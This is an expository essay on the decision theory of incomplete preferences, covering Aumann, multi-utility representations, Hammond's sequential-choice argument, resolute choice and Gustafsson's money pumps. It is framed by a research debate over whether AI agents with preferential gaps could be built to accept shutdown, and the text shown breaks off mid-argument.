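# The decision theory behind Sami Petersen's argument on incomplete preferences and sequential choice

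## Can there be a utility theory for someone who cannot compare every pair of options?

Decision theory studies how preferences should guide choice, and its standard models assume that a rational agent can rank any two options. Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, argued that an agent can lack some of these rankings and still avoid every sequence of choices that foreseeably leaves it worse off by its own standards. Elliott Thornley had proposed that an AI system might willingly let people shut it down if its preferences had such gaps, and John Wentworth and David Lorell had objected that the gaps lead an agent to follow plans that are worse than others open to it. Petersen responded with a choice rule for agents with incomplete preferences and a set of proofs about it. Most of the theory he relies on is much older than the shutdown problem and began with an economist's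 doubt about the axiom that an agent can rank every pair of options.

### Gaps and indifference

A prospect is anything an agent may end up with, either a certain outcome or a lottery over outcomes. The basic relation between prospects is weak preference, written X ≽ Y, which means that the agent regards X as at least as good as Y. If X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X, the agent strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X, it is indifferent, written X ~ Y. If neither X ≽ Y nor Y ≽ X, there is a preferential gap between X and Y. Completeness is the axiom that there are no preferential gaps.

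*Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø 2020) gives the example of a patient choosing between two treatments. One should add 20 years of life at 70 percent quality, the other 15 years at 90 percent. She may well have no preference, either because she is indifferent or because she cannot compare the two. Asking her which treatment she prefers will not reveal the reason, since her answer would be the same in both cases.

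A small improvement to one option can show whether someone is indifferent between two options or unable to compare them. Suppose a patient has no preference between two treatments, and the first is then improved to give her one extra week of life. If she had considered the two exactly equal, she should now prefer the first, so if she still has no preference, she did not consider them equal.

The same test works with a small worsening, or souring. Most of what follows uses three prospects: A, a souring of it called A−, and B. The agent prefers A to A− and can compare B with neither. If it were indifferent between A and B, it would have to prefer B to A−, because it prefers A to A−. It does not prefer B to A−, so there is a gap between A and B. This inference needs transitivity, the principle that X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z give X ≽ Z. Karni and Vierø build a similar test into their definitions. They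 take strict preference as basic and count an agent as indifferent between two prospects only if it strictly prefers exactly the same prospects to each. The agent prefers A to A− but not to B, so it cannot be indifferent between A− and B.

### What completeness does in the standard theorem

Expected utility theory rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem applies to an agent whose preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive, and satisfy independence (mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportions, never changes their order) and a continuity condition. Such an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. The numbers are unique once we choose a zero and a unit.

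Measuring utility with lotteries relies on completeness. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, we can find the utility of an outcome X between them by comparing X with a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. At p = 0 the agent prefers X, and at p = 1 it prefers the lottery. If its preferences are complete, it switches at a single p, which is the utility of X. If they are incomplete, there may be a range of probabilities at which it has no preference between X and the lottery, and then no single number is the utility of X. Karni and Vierø use a similar range, the sure sums that a person can rank neither above nor below a given lottery, to measure how incomplete her tastes are at that lottery.

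Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves found it "very dubious" whether an idealization that includes completeness is appropriate or even convenient, as quoted in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021). Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, thought all the axioms inaccurate as a description of real people, but completeness was the one he found "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". He pointed out that some choices are hypothetical and will never arise, and others are too complex for an honest judgement. Someone might prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 percent chance of coffee and a 25 percent chance of tea, prefer the lottery when the odds are reversed, and decline to say at what odds she would be indifferent. Aumann asked whether rationality requires her to say.

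These examples make it plausible that someone can have gaps in her preferences without being confused. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that the gaps could still leave her worse off, and the examples don't rule that out.

### Aumann's one-way utility function

Aumann kept the rest of the theory and asked how much of it survives. His assumptions about preferences over lotteries come to three:

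- Weak preference is transitive, and every lottery is at least as good as itself.
- X ≽ Y exactly when any mixture of X with a third lottery Z is at least as good as the same mixture of Y with Z. This is independence.
- If every mixture of X and Y that gives X some positive probability, however small, is strictly better than Z, then Z is not strictly better than Y. This is continuity, in a weak form. As McCarthy and colleagues point out, Aumann considered a stronger condition, on which Y would have to be at least as good as Z, and thought it too strong for his purposes.

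With finitely many basic outcomes, it follows that there is a utility function u whose expected values respect the agent's preferences. If X ≻ Y then u(X) > u(Y), and if X ~ Y then u(X) = u(Y). The converses need not hold. If u(X) > u(Y), the agent does not prefer Y to X, but it may be unable to compare the two.

Suppose someone ranks bundles of apples and oranges only when one bundle has at least as much of both, and values a lottery over bundles by the average number of each fruit. If (x, y) is a bundle of x apples and y oranges, she has a gap between (3,1) and (1,2). The function x + y is a utility function for her in Aumann's sense, because more of either fruit always raises it, and it assigns these bundles 4 and 3. But x + 3y is also a utility function for her, and it assigns them 6 and 7. The same is true of any weighted sum of x and y with positive weights. An observer who knows only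 x + y can't work out what she prefers, because it also assigns 4 and 3 to (3,1) and (2,1), and she does prefer (3,1) to (2,1).

Geometry helps explain why such functions exist and why there are so many. By independence, whether X ≽ Y depends only on the direction of the change from Y to X. The directions that count as improvements form a cone: multiplying an improvement by a positive number gives another improvement, and so does adding two together. For the fruit, the cone is the quarter of the plane in which neither quantity falls. A utility function corresponds to a straight line through the origin with every strict improvement on one side. A quarter-plane leaves room to tilt that line, and each tilt gives a different exchange rate between apples and oranges. If the cone filled half the plane, there would be only one such line, and the preferences would be complete. With more outcomes,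 the same reasoning applies with a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent in place of the line.

Aumann's paper needed correcting twice. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom: A Correction* (Aumann 1964) withdrew the original paper's Theorem B as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preference order, as two do for the fruit, or if either of two stronger conditions replaces his continuity assumption. Theorem C needed a corresponding correction. The Econometric Society's *Online Comments* list the second notice, *Another corrigendum to utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2019), as the correction of a minor error. McCarthy and colleagues separately prove that a one-way utility function exists for lotteries over any finite or countably infinite set of outcomes, using the stronger continuity condition that Aumann set aside.

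### Recovering the preferences from a set of utilities

If one utility function loses information, the natural remedy is to use several. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, showed that this recovers everything. Under their axioms there is a set U of utility functions such that

X ≽ Y if and only if u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every u in U,

where u(X) is the expected value of u under X. For the fruit, two functions are enough: the number of apples and the number of oranges. The agent strictly prefers X when no function in the set ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. She is indifferent when all the functions give a tie. A gap is a disagreement, with some function higher for X and another higher for Y. This also explains the small-improvement test. Apples favour (3,1) over (1,2) by two and oranges favour (1,2) by one, so adding half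 an orange to (3,1) leaves the disagreement in place.

In the picture, each utility function marks out a half-plane that contains the cone of improvements. Each half-plane also contains points outside the cone, but the overlap of all of them is exactly the cone, provided the cone includes its own edges. This is why the theorem needs a stronger continuity condition than Aumann's. The condition requires that if X₁ ≽ Y₁, X₂ ≽ Y₂ and so on along two sequences of lotteries that converge to X and Y, then X ≽ Y.

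The set is unique only in a loose sense, because one can rescale its members, add constants to them, or include their weighted averages without changing the preferences. One could even replace "apples" and "oranges" with all their weighted sums with positive weights. The result also has a limited domain. Dubra and colleagues had asked whether it extends to lotteries with finitely many possible results, drawn from an arbitrary set of outcomes. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, proved that it does if that set is finite or countably infinite and fails otherwise, so the failure does not affect ordinary finite decision problems.

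Leonetti suggests reading the representation as what several complete rankings agree on, perhaps the rankings of an agent unsure of its future tastes. This reading is helpful, but the theorem does not require the agent to have several rankings or to be in the process of settling on one.

### Lederman's case against independence

All of this assumes the independence axiom. Lederman (*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, 2023) argues that anyone who gives up completeness should give up independence too.

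Lederman's example is again a consumer of apples and oranges, but the pairs now stand for changes to what she already has. She has no preference between (0,0), which is no change, and (4,−2), and none between (0,0) and (−2,4). If a fair coin decides which of the two trades she gets, she gains an apple and an orange on average. She clearly prefers (1,1) to no change, so on the expected-value approach she should prefer the coin toss to no change. Yet however the coin lands, she ends up with something she does not prefer to what she had. He proposes an axiom, Negative Dominance, that rules this out. Under this axiom, an agent strictly prefers one lottery to another only if it strictly prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Every plausible theory of complete preferences satisfies it.

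One might reply that the fault lies in averaging across two fruits at once. Lederman's main result blocks this reply. He assumes only that she values a gamble at its average when a single fruit is at stake, and lets independence do the rest. With two of each fruit the argument runs as follows:

1. A fair gamble on gaining or losing two apples is as good as no change, and so is a fair gamble on gaining or losing two oranges.
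2. By independence, a coin toss between these gambles is as good as no change. It has four equally likely results: (2,0), (−2,0), (0,2) and (0,−2).
3. Improve (−2,0) to (−2,2), and (0,−2) to (2,−2). By independence the new lottery is strictly better than no change.
4. Regroup the results. (0,2) and (−2,2) differ only in apples, so a fair gamble between them is as good as (−1,2). (2,0) and (2,−2) differ only in oranges, and a fair gamble between them is as good as (2,−1).
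5. By independence once more, the whole lottery is as good as a coin toss between (−1,2) and (2,−1). So she strictly prefers this coin toss to no change, though she prefers neither of its outcomes to no change.

The conflict remains even if she dislikes risk within each fruit, or if she accepts some trades between the fruits but still has enough gaps in her preferences. Lederman gives up independence and shows that replacing it with Negative Dominance gives a consistent theory.

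A defender of the set of utilities can at least explain why the agent would prefer the final coin toss. Counted in apples, it is worth half an apple because of (2,−1). Counted in oranges, it is worth half an orange because of (−1,2). Both measures favour the toss, although they disagree about whether each outcome is an improvement. It is less clear that this is a good enough reason to take it. If the agent could repeat the toss many times, she would almost certainly finish with more of both fruits, which supports independence. That argument is much weaker for a single toss, and Negative Dominance is hard to dismiss. The dispute is only about lotteries, so it does not affect Petersen's results for choices without chance. For uncertain choices, however, he represents the agent by a set of probability and desirability functions, which puts him in the tradition that Lederman criticises.

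A related dispute is whether rationality requires an agent to prefer the gamble with better chances when she cannot compare what the gambles yield on any outcome of a coin toss. With the options from the running example, one gamble could yield A on heads and B on tails, and another B on heads and A− on tails. Each gives an even chance of B, but the first otherwise yields A and the second A−, so the first has the better chances. Yet the agent cannot compare A with B, which the gambles yield on heads, or B with A−, which they yield on tails. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that rationality does require her to prefer the first gamble in cases like this. That preference is consistent with Negative Dominance, since she prefers A, a possible outcome of the first gamble, to A−, a possible outcome of the second.

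### Choosing from a single menu

A theory of preference also has to specify what the agent may choose. With complete preferences, the usual rule is optimality, which requires the agent to choose a prospect at least as good as every other on the menu. If the menu contains only A and B, and the agent cannot compare them, neither is optimal. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, concludes that the rule is too strong, because an agent should normally be permitted to choose either of two incomparable options. The common replacement is maximality, which permits choosing an option if no available option is strictly better.

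Any option that maximizes one of the agent's one-way utility functions, as in Aumann's theorem, is maximal, because a strictly better option would have a higher utility. But not every maximal option maximizes one of these functions. Suppose the fruit consumer can choose (3,0), (0,3) or (1,1). All three are maximal. With weights p and q, the bundles are worth 3p, 3q and p + q, and the larger of 3p and 3q is always more than p + q, so no weighted sum selects (1,1). Following maximality is therefore different from picking one of these utility functions and maximizing it.

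Bradley thinks maximality needs amending because he also doubts transitivity. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, transitivity requires X ≽ Z, but someone who accepts gaps in their preferences may not want to compare X and Z. His example is a teacher who knows her students' marks only as ranges. She ranks Ann above Bob because Ann is definitely better at maths and their ranges for English overlap. She ranks Bob and Carol equal because each is better at one subject. She leaves Ann and Carol unranked because their ranges overlap in both subjects, and this violates transitivity. The example is not wholly convincing, because when each of two students is better at one subject, that is a standard reason for calling them incomparable. If the teacher said this of Bob and Carol, her only ranking would be Ann above Bob, which is transitive.

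Bradley replaces transitivity with Suzumura consistency, a condition introduced by the economist Kotaro Suzumura. It rules out any cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one, so if X₁ ≽ X₂ ≽ … ≽ Xₙ, then Xₙ is not strictly better than X₁. The condition is weaker than transitivity but implies it when preferences are complete. It is also necessary and sufficient for the preferences to have a complete and transitive extension, a ranking that compares every pair of options and preserves all the original weak and strict preferences.

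Suppose the agent prefers A to B, is indifferent between B and C, and cannot compare A with C. (B here is not the B of the running example.) These preferences are Suzumura consistent but not transitive. From the menu of all three, maximality permits A and C, since no option is strictly preferred to either. Bradley objects that maximality permits C but not B, when a rule should permit both or neither of two options between which the agent is indifferent. His rule, strong maximality, first removes every option to which another on the menu is strictly preferred. It then removes any option indifferent to one already removed, and repeats this step until no more can be removed. In this example, it removes B and then C, leaving only A.

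This verdict is reasonable because any complete and transitive ranking that respects the agent's preferences must put A above C, and strong maximality forbids only options that are forbidden under every such ranking. The drawback is that C is permissible when the menu is A and C, and when it is B and C, but not when all three are available. Bradley accepts this, and proves that his rule permits at least one option from every finite menu if and only if preferences are Suzumura consistent.

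If preferences are transitive, the two rules agree. Strong maximality forbids everything that maximality forbids, since it first removes every option to which another is strictly preferred. Conversely, suppose strong maximality forbids X. Then a chain of indifferences on the menu links X to some Z, and the menu contains a Y with Y ≻ Z. Transitivity gives X ~ Z. Since Y ≽ Z and Z ≽ X, it also gives Y ≽ X. If X ≽ Y were also true, then Z ≽ X and X ≽ Y would give Z ≽ Y, which contradicts Y ≻ Z. So Y ≻ X, and maximality forbids X too.

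The preferences in the running example are transitive, so the agent may make the same choices whichever rule it follows. When offered A, A− and B, it may take A or B, but not A−. If A is no longer on offer, it may take A−.

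## How should someone choose when one decision leads to another?

A may be unavailable because of the agent's own earlier choice. Suppose the agent has A and can keep it or give it up. If it gives A up, it then chooses between B and A−. Decision theorists draw such problems as decision trees, diagrams of successive choices and chance events that end in outcomes. Each choice or chance event is a node, and everything that can follow from a node is a subtree. In this tree, the agent may find each step acceptable and still end up with A−, although it could have kept A.

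The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives an example with the same structure, from the philosopher John Broome. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Abraham cannot weigh obedience against his son's life, so it seems permissible for him to set out. At the foot of the mountain he still cannot weigh them, so it seems permissible to turn back. But turning back is worse than never having left, because the journey has damaged the trust between father and son. Staying at home corresponds to A, the sacrifice to B, and turning back to A−.

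### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Theorists first studied trees like this because people's tastes change. Hammond, in *Rationality in Economics*, uses the example of Odysseus, who would most like to hear the Sirens and sail on, but knows that once he hears them he will want to steer onto the rocks. There are three ways he might choose:

- A naive chooser picks the best-looking plan at each step without asking whether he will keep to it. He sails within earshot, intending to sail on, and is shipwrecked.
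- A sophisticated chooser predicts his later choices and picks the best plan that he would in fact carry out. He stays out of earshot.
- A resolute chooser picks a plan at the start and keeps to it. He listens and sails on, although by then he would rather not.

In the legend, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast. Hammond treats this as adding an option to the decision tree, so the example does not settle how to choose when no such option exists.

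In the running example, the agent's tastes never change. If it is naive, it compares A, B and A− as if they were on a single menu. Maximality permits A and B, so it may give up A to get B. At the second node it compares only B and A−, and maximality permits both, so it may take A−. If it is resolute, it settles on A or B at the start and never ends up with A−.

A sophisticated agent has to predict what it will do at the second node. Giving up A is acceptable if it will then take B, but a mistake if it will then take A−. Its preferences permit either choice, so it can't use them to predict which one it will make.

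### Hammond's premises

Peter Hammond, an economist, argued in 1988 that rational behaviour in decision trees must reveal complete preferences. Petersen later used the same kind of tree for his own proofs. Leaving chance aside, Hammond's argument has three premises:

1. *Some choice is always permitted.* A rule for behaviour permits at least one option at every choice node of every finite tree.
2. *Subtrees stand alone.* The rule permits the same options at a node as it would if the subtree starting there were the whole problem. Hammond calls this dynamic consistency. It is a form of separability, the principle that choice at a point in a tree depends only on what lies ahead.
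3. *Only consequences matter.* If two trees make the same outcomes available, permitted behaviour leads to the same outcomes in both. Hammond calls this consequentialism.

An agent that has the running preferences and follows maximality cannot satisfy all three:

1. From a single menu of A, B and A−, it may take A or B but not A−.
2. The two-step tree makes the same three outcomes available. By the third premise, permitted behaviour in the tree can lead to A and to B, but not to A−.
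3. The only way to reach B is to give up A, so giving up A is permissible.
4. If the choice between B and A− were the whole problem, the agent could take either.
5. By the second premise, it may therefore take either at the second node of the tree.
6. So it may give up A and then take A−, which contradicts step 2.

Hammond regards the second premise as almost a tautology, since one can define behaviour at a node as behaviour in the subtree that starts there. Even the naive Odysseus satisfies it. The third premise is more substantial. Hammond traces it to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who thought it did not matter whether a player makes moves one at a time or gives an umpire a complete strategy in advance. This is plausible here, because an agent that would reject A− in a single choice seems to have no new reason to accept it when the same choice is split into two steps.

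But one could accept this and give up the second premise instead. The agent would then reject A− at the second node because A used to be available. Hammond objects that the agent would have to remember what it had passed up. He illustrates this with a planner who ranks one social state above another only if everyone affected does. Two people both prefer w to y and x to z, but disagree about every other pair of these four states. The planner first chooses whether to face a choice between w and z or one between x and y. If he goes for w, he must later remember to reject z because x was once available. Hammond then asks whether the planner had passed up something even better than w before this tree began. If he had, the tree leaves out part of the problem.

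Such an agent would need a longer memory, and someone describing its problem would need to know where the problem started. These practical drawbacks do not show that its choices are irrational.

### What the theorem excludes

Hammond's general proof shows where gaps cause trouble. Say that X is revealed to be at least as good as Y if the rule permits X when only X and Y are available. This relation is complete from the outset, because the first premise guarantees that the rule permits something from every pair. Transitivity takes more work. By considering trees in which two members of a menu form a subtree, Hammond derives two facts:

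- If the rule permits X from a menu, it also permits X from the pair of X and any other member Y.
- If the rule permits X from a menu, and permits Y from the pair of X and Y, it also permits Y from the whole menu.

Suppose the rule permits X when the options are X and Y, and permits Y when the options are Y and Z. It must permit at least one option from the menu of all three. If it permits Z, then by the second fact it also permits Y, and if it permits Y, it also permits X. So in every case it permits X from that menu, and by the first fact it also permits X when only X and Z are available.

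The agent in the running example may choose A− over B, and may choose B over A. If these permissions were transitive, it could also choose A− over A, but that choice is impermissible. The agent's preferential gaps therefore appear in its behaviour as indifference that isn't transitive.

Grilo (2026) posted an AI-written summary of Hammond's 1988 paper *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* under the same title, and Hammond praised the summary. In the comments, Anthony DiGiovanni objected that Hammond's result concerns only how an agent's behaviour can be represented, and does not show that the agent should have complete preferences when it deliberates. Grilo agreed. If a rule permits choosing either of two options, they are equally good under the theorem, whether the agent is indifferent between them or cannot compare them.

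An agent with gaps can even satisfy all three premises. Hammond points out that every complete and transitive ranking corresponds to some behaviour that satisfies them. The agent in the running example could therefore always choose as if it ranked A above B and B above A−, without having those preferences. It would behave this way if it maximized one of its one-way utility functions. But the theorem does rule out an agent that is free to choose either of two incomparable options wherever they appear, as maximality allows.

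Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, again reaches completeness from an idea about regret, meaning regret over a foreseeable mistake rather than bad luck. In his example, taken from the statistician Leonard Savage, a man buying a new car is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because that is little compared with the price of the car. The man then realizes that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car.

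Hammond assumes that at least one option on every menu is not regrettable. Preferences are "prerational" if some rule for behaviour leads, in every finite tree and each of its subtrees, to exactly the outcomes that are not regrettable. He proves that preferences are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a version of Savage's sure-thing principle, which is a condition similar to independence for events without given probabilities.

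Hammond concludes that this excludes incomparable consequences, but his argument again assumes completeness from the start. At least one option in each pair is not regrettable, and by definition the agent weakly prefers that one. Hammond quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow: "Abstention from a decision cannot exist." Even if that is true, an agent that has to pick one of two options can still be unable to compare them. In the running example, A− is regrettable on the full menu but not when the only alternative is B, so the theorem excludes those preferences for the same reason as before.

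### McClennen's reply

The philosopher Edward McClennen separated the assumptions behind such results in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, describes three of his conditions:

- *Dynamic consistency:* if a plan is acceptable at the start, its remaining steps stay acceptable as the agent carries it out.
- *Normal and extensive form coincidence:* the agent plans for the same outcome whether it makes one choice or several.
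- *Separability:* the rest of a plan is acceptable at a node exactly when it would be acceptable as a new plan starting there.

McClennen uses "dynamic consistency" to mean agreement between plans and later choices, while Hammond uses it to mean what McClennen calls separability. In the chapter *Consequentialist constructions*, McClennen notes that Hammond's consequentialism implies separability.

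Odysseus cannot meet all three conditions. If he is naive, he abandons his plan. If he is sophisticated, he keeps to his plan but misses the song, which he would have heard if he could have settled everything in one choice. If he is resolute, he gets the outcome he wanted at the start, but within earshot of the Sirens he acts differently from someone whose voyage began there. McClennen defends resolute choice and gives up separability.

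His dispute with Hammond was chiefly about the independence axiom. Suppose someone prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. These preferences violate independence, because the second pair is just the first with a 75 percent chance of nothing mixed into each option. Now suppose she has a 25 percent chance of getting to choose between the sure $3,000 and the 80 percent gamble. Beforehand, she wants to plan on the gamble, since this gives her a 20 percent chance of $4,000 overall, but if she gets to choose, she will prefer the sure $3,000.

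Hammond takes cases like this to show that violating independence is irrational. Rabinowicz (1995), in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, observes that a sophisticated chooser can violate independence without starting plans she will abandon, because she can foresee that she will take the sure sum, and plan accordingly.

McClennen thinks her foresight can cost her money. If her preference for the 20 percent chance is strong enough, she would pay someone $10, whatever happens, to take the gamble for her. A resolute chooser would take the gamble herself and be $10 better off however chance turned out. In *The feasibility of resolute choice*, he considers the reply that people can make resolutions but cannot carry them out. If that is right, the plan without the fee was never available to her, and she has lost nothing by paying.

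Verbeek, following the philosopher David Velleman, has a different doubt about McClennen's argument. It makes sense to judge a plan by its success, but to judge a procedure for planning that way, we would already need a view of how to choose rationally between procedures.

Separability also needs a restriction when a tree involves chance. Suppose the probability of reaching a node is zero. The agent's plan for that node makes no difference to its prospects, so consequentialism permits every plan there. Separability then permits every choice at that node when it is treated as the start of its own tree. Hammond acknowledges that, without a restriction, his premises would make every agent indifferent between all lotteries. He avoids this by removing branches with zero probability, or by applying separability only to nodes that the agent may reach. The restriction is reasonable, but it makes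 separability look less like a tautology.

In his book, McClennen derives both independence and the existence of a preference ordering from his conditions, so giving up separability also removes this support for completeness. In the two-step tree, a resolute agent can give up A, take B because it planned to, and still choose as it would from a single menu.

### What a resolute agent has to do

Writers on resolute choice disagree about what it involves. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) distinguishes six versions and rejects them all. In the simplest, the agent follows its plan even when it prefers not to. In others, adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences or makes it unable to deviate. In still others, the agent comes to care about steadfastness, either through a second-order preference or because it counts keeping to the plan as part of the outcome. In the least demanding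 version, which Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers to do something else.

According to Piper's *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen's own account requires that the agent can defend its plan both when making it and when acting on it. Coordinating its choices over time saves resources that the agent values at both times.

The philosopher David Gauthier assesses ways of deliberating instead of single actions. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) explains his view with two farmers, one of whom could help with the other's harvest now in return for help later. The second farmer would do best to accept the help and give none in return, but the first will help only if he expects the second to reciprocate. Gauthier proposes that people should keep an assurance unless doing so would leave them worse off than if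 they had never given it. By this test the second farmer should return the help, because both farmers do better than if each had harvested alone.

The same test can apply to resolutions. Someone plans to watch one episode of a television show, but knows that after the first she will want a second. If she could not make resolutions, she would watch none. After the first episode she still prefers having watched one to having watched none, so by the test she should stop. But she would now rather watch another. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* objects that if her actions are to be judged by her preferences, they should now be judged by her new preferences, and by those the best way of deliberating is one that lets her continue. Gauthier later had doubts about extending his test to temptation.

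This objection does not apply to the two-step tree, and neither does the broader one that resoluteness means acting against present preference. The agent's preferences stay the same throughout, and at the second node it does not prefer A− to B, so taking B does not go against its preferences. By Gauthier's test, the agent should also take B. If it would have kept A without a plan, taking B does not leave it worse off, since it does not prefer A to B.

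Resoluteness is therefore much easier to defend for gaps than for violations of independence, where the agent has to turn down something it prefers. Resoluteness still conflicts with separability, because the agent treats its plan as a reason to take B, although it could equally well have taken A− if it had started at the second node.

### Predicting a choice that preferences leave open

A sophisticated agent might try to avoid A− without relying on resolutions. The usual method is backward induction. The agent works out what it would do at the last choice in the tree, replaces that node with the result, and repeats this for each earlier choice until it reaches the first node. Gustafsson points out that it is unclear how to continue if the agent cannot rule out either of two later options.

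Ties often cause no problem, because if an agent with constant, transitive preferences is indifferent between two final outcomes, both compare with A in the same way, and the agent need not know which one it would take. Ties matter more when tastes change or independence fails, because the agent may care at the start about a choice it will later be indifferent to. Gaps can matter even when tastes are constant, because two outcomes with a gap between them, such as B and A−, can compare differently with A.

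The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz handled open choices by making a copy of the tree for each option the agent might take at an open node, fixing that option in the copy, and then continuing backwards. The acceptable plans are those that result from at least one copy. In the copy where the agent would take B, the first choice is between A and B, so it may keep A or give it up. In the copy where it would take A−, the first choice is between A and A−, so it keeps A. Neither copy yields the plan of giving up A and taking A−.

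Splitting the tree identifies acceptable plans but does not ensure that the agent carries them out. The agent may give up A because it expects to take B, then find at the second node that its preferences still permit A−. Verbeek reports that Rabinowicz calls a plan performable if the agent has no reason to deviate from it after starting it. The plans to take B and to take A− are both performable in this sense.

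In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), Rabinowicz argues that foresight and resoluteness are compatible. A "wise" chooser looks ahead, but may also adjust its preferences to the plan it has chosen, which requires giving up a form of separability. The two-step tree requires a smaller departure from separability, because the plan only has to decide between two options when the agent prefers neither. An agent that fully accepts separability can't let its plan decide even then. If it wants to be sure of avoiding A−, it has to keep A at the first node, even though it does not prefer A to B.

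## Can incomplete preferences lead someone into a sure loss?

In the two-step tree, an agent that keeps A as a precaution loses nothing, because it doesn't prefer either of the other outcomes to A. Gustafsson argues that in a longer tree, the same caution leads the agent into a money pump, a series of offers through which an agent's preferences lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free.

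### What a money pump has to show

Gustafsson opens with a version of an example from 1955. A candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much better. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges him $20 for each swap. After three swaps he has his first offer back and is $60 poorer.

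This does not show that his preferences are irrational, since he may not have known what the dean would offer next, and anyone can lose money to someone who knows more. Gustafsson therefore holds that a loss shows irrationality only if an otherwise rational agent would end up paying despite knowing the whole set-up in advance. A candidate who looks ahead avoids the loss, because he foresees that he would pay for the last swap and so stops at the assistant professorship.

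The dean can get around this by asking for money first. He offers to leave the candidate alone for $20. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer to swap the full professorship for the associate one, and if the candidate refuses that too, for the assistant one. The candidate would accept the last offer, so when he is offered the associate professorship, he is in effect choosing between associate and assistant, and would take associate. At the start, then, he is choosing between paying $20 to stay a full professor and becoming an associate professor, and he pays.

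This pump is forcing, because rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. In a non-forcing pump, going along is never irrational, but at some step the agent could rationally do something else. Such deans are rare, but under what Gustafsson calls the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, if some preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

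He uses money pumps to defend the axioms of expected utility theory in a fixed order. After strict cycles like the candidate's, he argues for completeness without relying on any of the other axioms. His argument for transitivity relies on completeness, his argument for independence relies on both, and his argument for continuity (which he describes as almost a money pump) relies on all three. If the argument for completeness fails, the later ones lose a premise.

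### A loss the agent can avoid

Gaps have to make some difference to choice before anyone can exploit them. If we took an agent that maximizes expected utility and relabelled all its indifferences as gaps, it would be no easier to pump. Gustafsson uses two principles to supply the difference:

- *Weak Insensitivity to Souring:* if there is a gap between two prospects, at least one of them has a souring that leaves the gap in place. He treats this as part of what he means by a gap.
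- *Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity:* if one of the two has such a souring, so does the other. This is a real assumption about rational preferences. He thinks that if the comparison is perplexing enough to absorb a small loss on one side, it should absorb one on the other.

Both are easy to accept if a set of utility functions represents the agent's preferences, as in the theorem of Dubra and colleagues, because two functions that disagree about which option is better will still disagree after a small enough loss to either option.

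The first pump is the two-step tree. If the agent ends up with A−, it has paid to get back the A it started with. But it could also take B, which it doesn't consider worse than A, and the exploiter would then have swapped B for an A that may be no use to him. The pump is therefore non-forcing, since the agent's preferences allow the loss but don't require it. At most, it shows that an agent with preferential gaps should be careful.

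### Why giving up A might be irrational

Gustafsson tries to turn this advice into a requirement. His rule, Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, applies when an agent that knows the tree can have X now or face a later choice between X− and Y. Unless it prefers Y to X−, it must take X. He derives the rule from four principles. For the two-step tree, the derivation runs as follows:

1. Giving up A and then taking A− violates a requirement of rationality. This is *the Irrationality of Single Sourings*, which applies to every tree of this shape.
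2. So at least one of the two choices is irrational. This follows from *Rational Decomposition*: if an agent's beliefs and preferences are in order, a sequence of choices is irrational only if some choice in it is.
3. Taking A− is not irrational, because the agent does not prefer B, the only alternative left. This uses *Decision-Tree Separability*, Gustafsson's form of separability, so the loss of A no longer counts.
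4. So giving up A is irrational if the agent goes on to take A−.
5. So giving up A is irrational whatever the agent goes on to do. This uses *Future-Choice Independence*: whether a choice is rational now does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.

Step 3 fits with what the agent would regret if it ended up with A−. It would regret turning down A at the first node, since it prefers A to A−, but not turning down B at the second, since it does not prefer B to A−.

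Step 5 is more surprising. Future-Choice Independence allows the agent's beliefs about its later choices to matter, but not the choices themselves. But the derivation assumes nothing about those beliefs, so the rule also applies to an agent that is certain it will take B. Gustafsson grants that this may seem puzzling.

### A pump that forces the loss

The agent again starts with A and now faces up to four offers. A−− is a souring of A−, and B− is a souring of B. The agent has gaps between A and both versions of B, and between B and all three versions of A.

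| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It gets A− | It faces offer 2 |
| 2 | It gets A−− | It faces offer 3 |
| 3 | It gets B | It faces offer 4 |
| 4 | It gets B− | It keeps A |

The agent works backwards from the last offer:

1. At offer 4 it may take B− or keep A, since it prefers neither. This uses Separability, because the agent has by then turned down B.
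2. At offer 3 it can have B for certain, or go on to a choice between B− and A. Precaution requires it to take B.
3. At offer 2 it predicts that it would take B next, so it is really choosing between A−− and B. It may do either.
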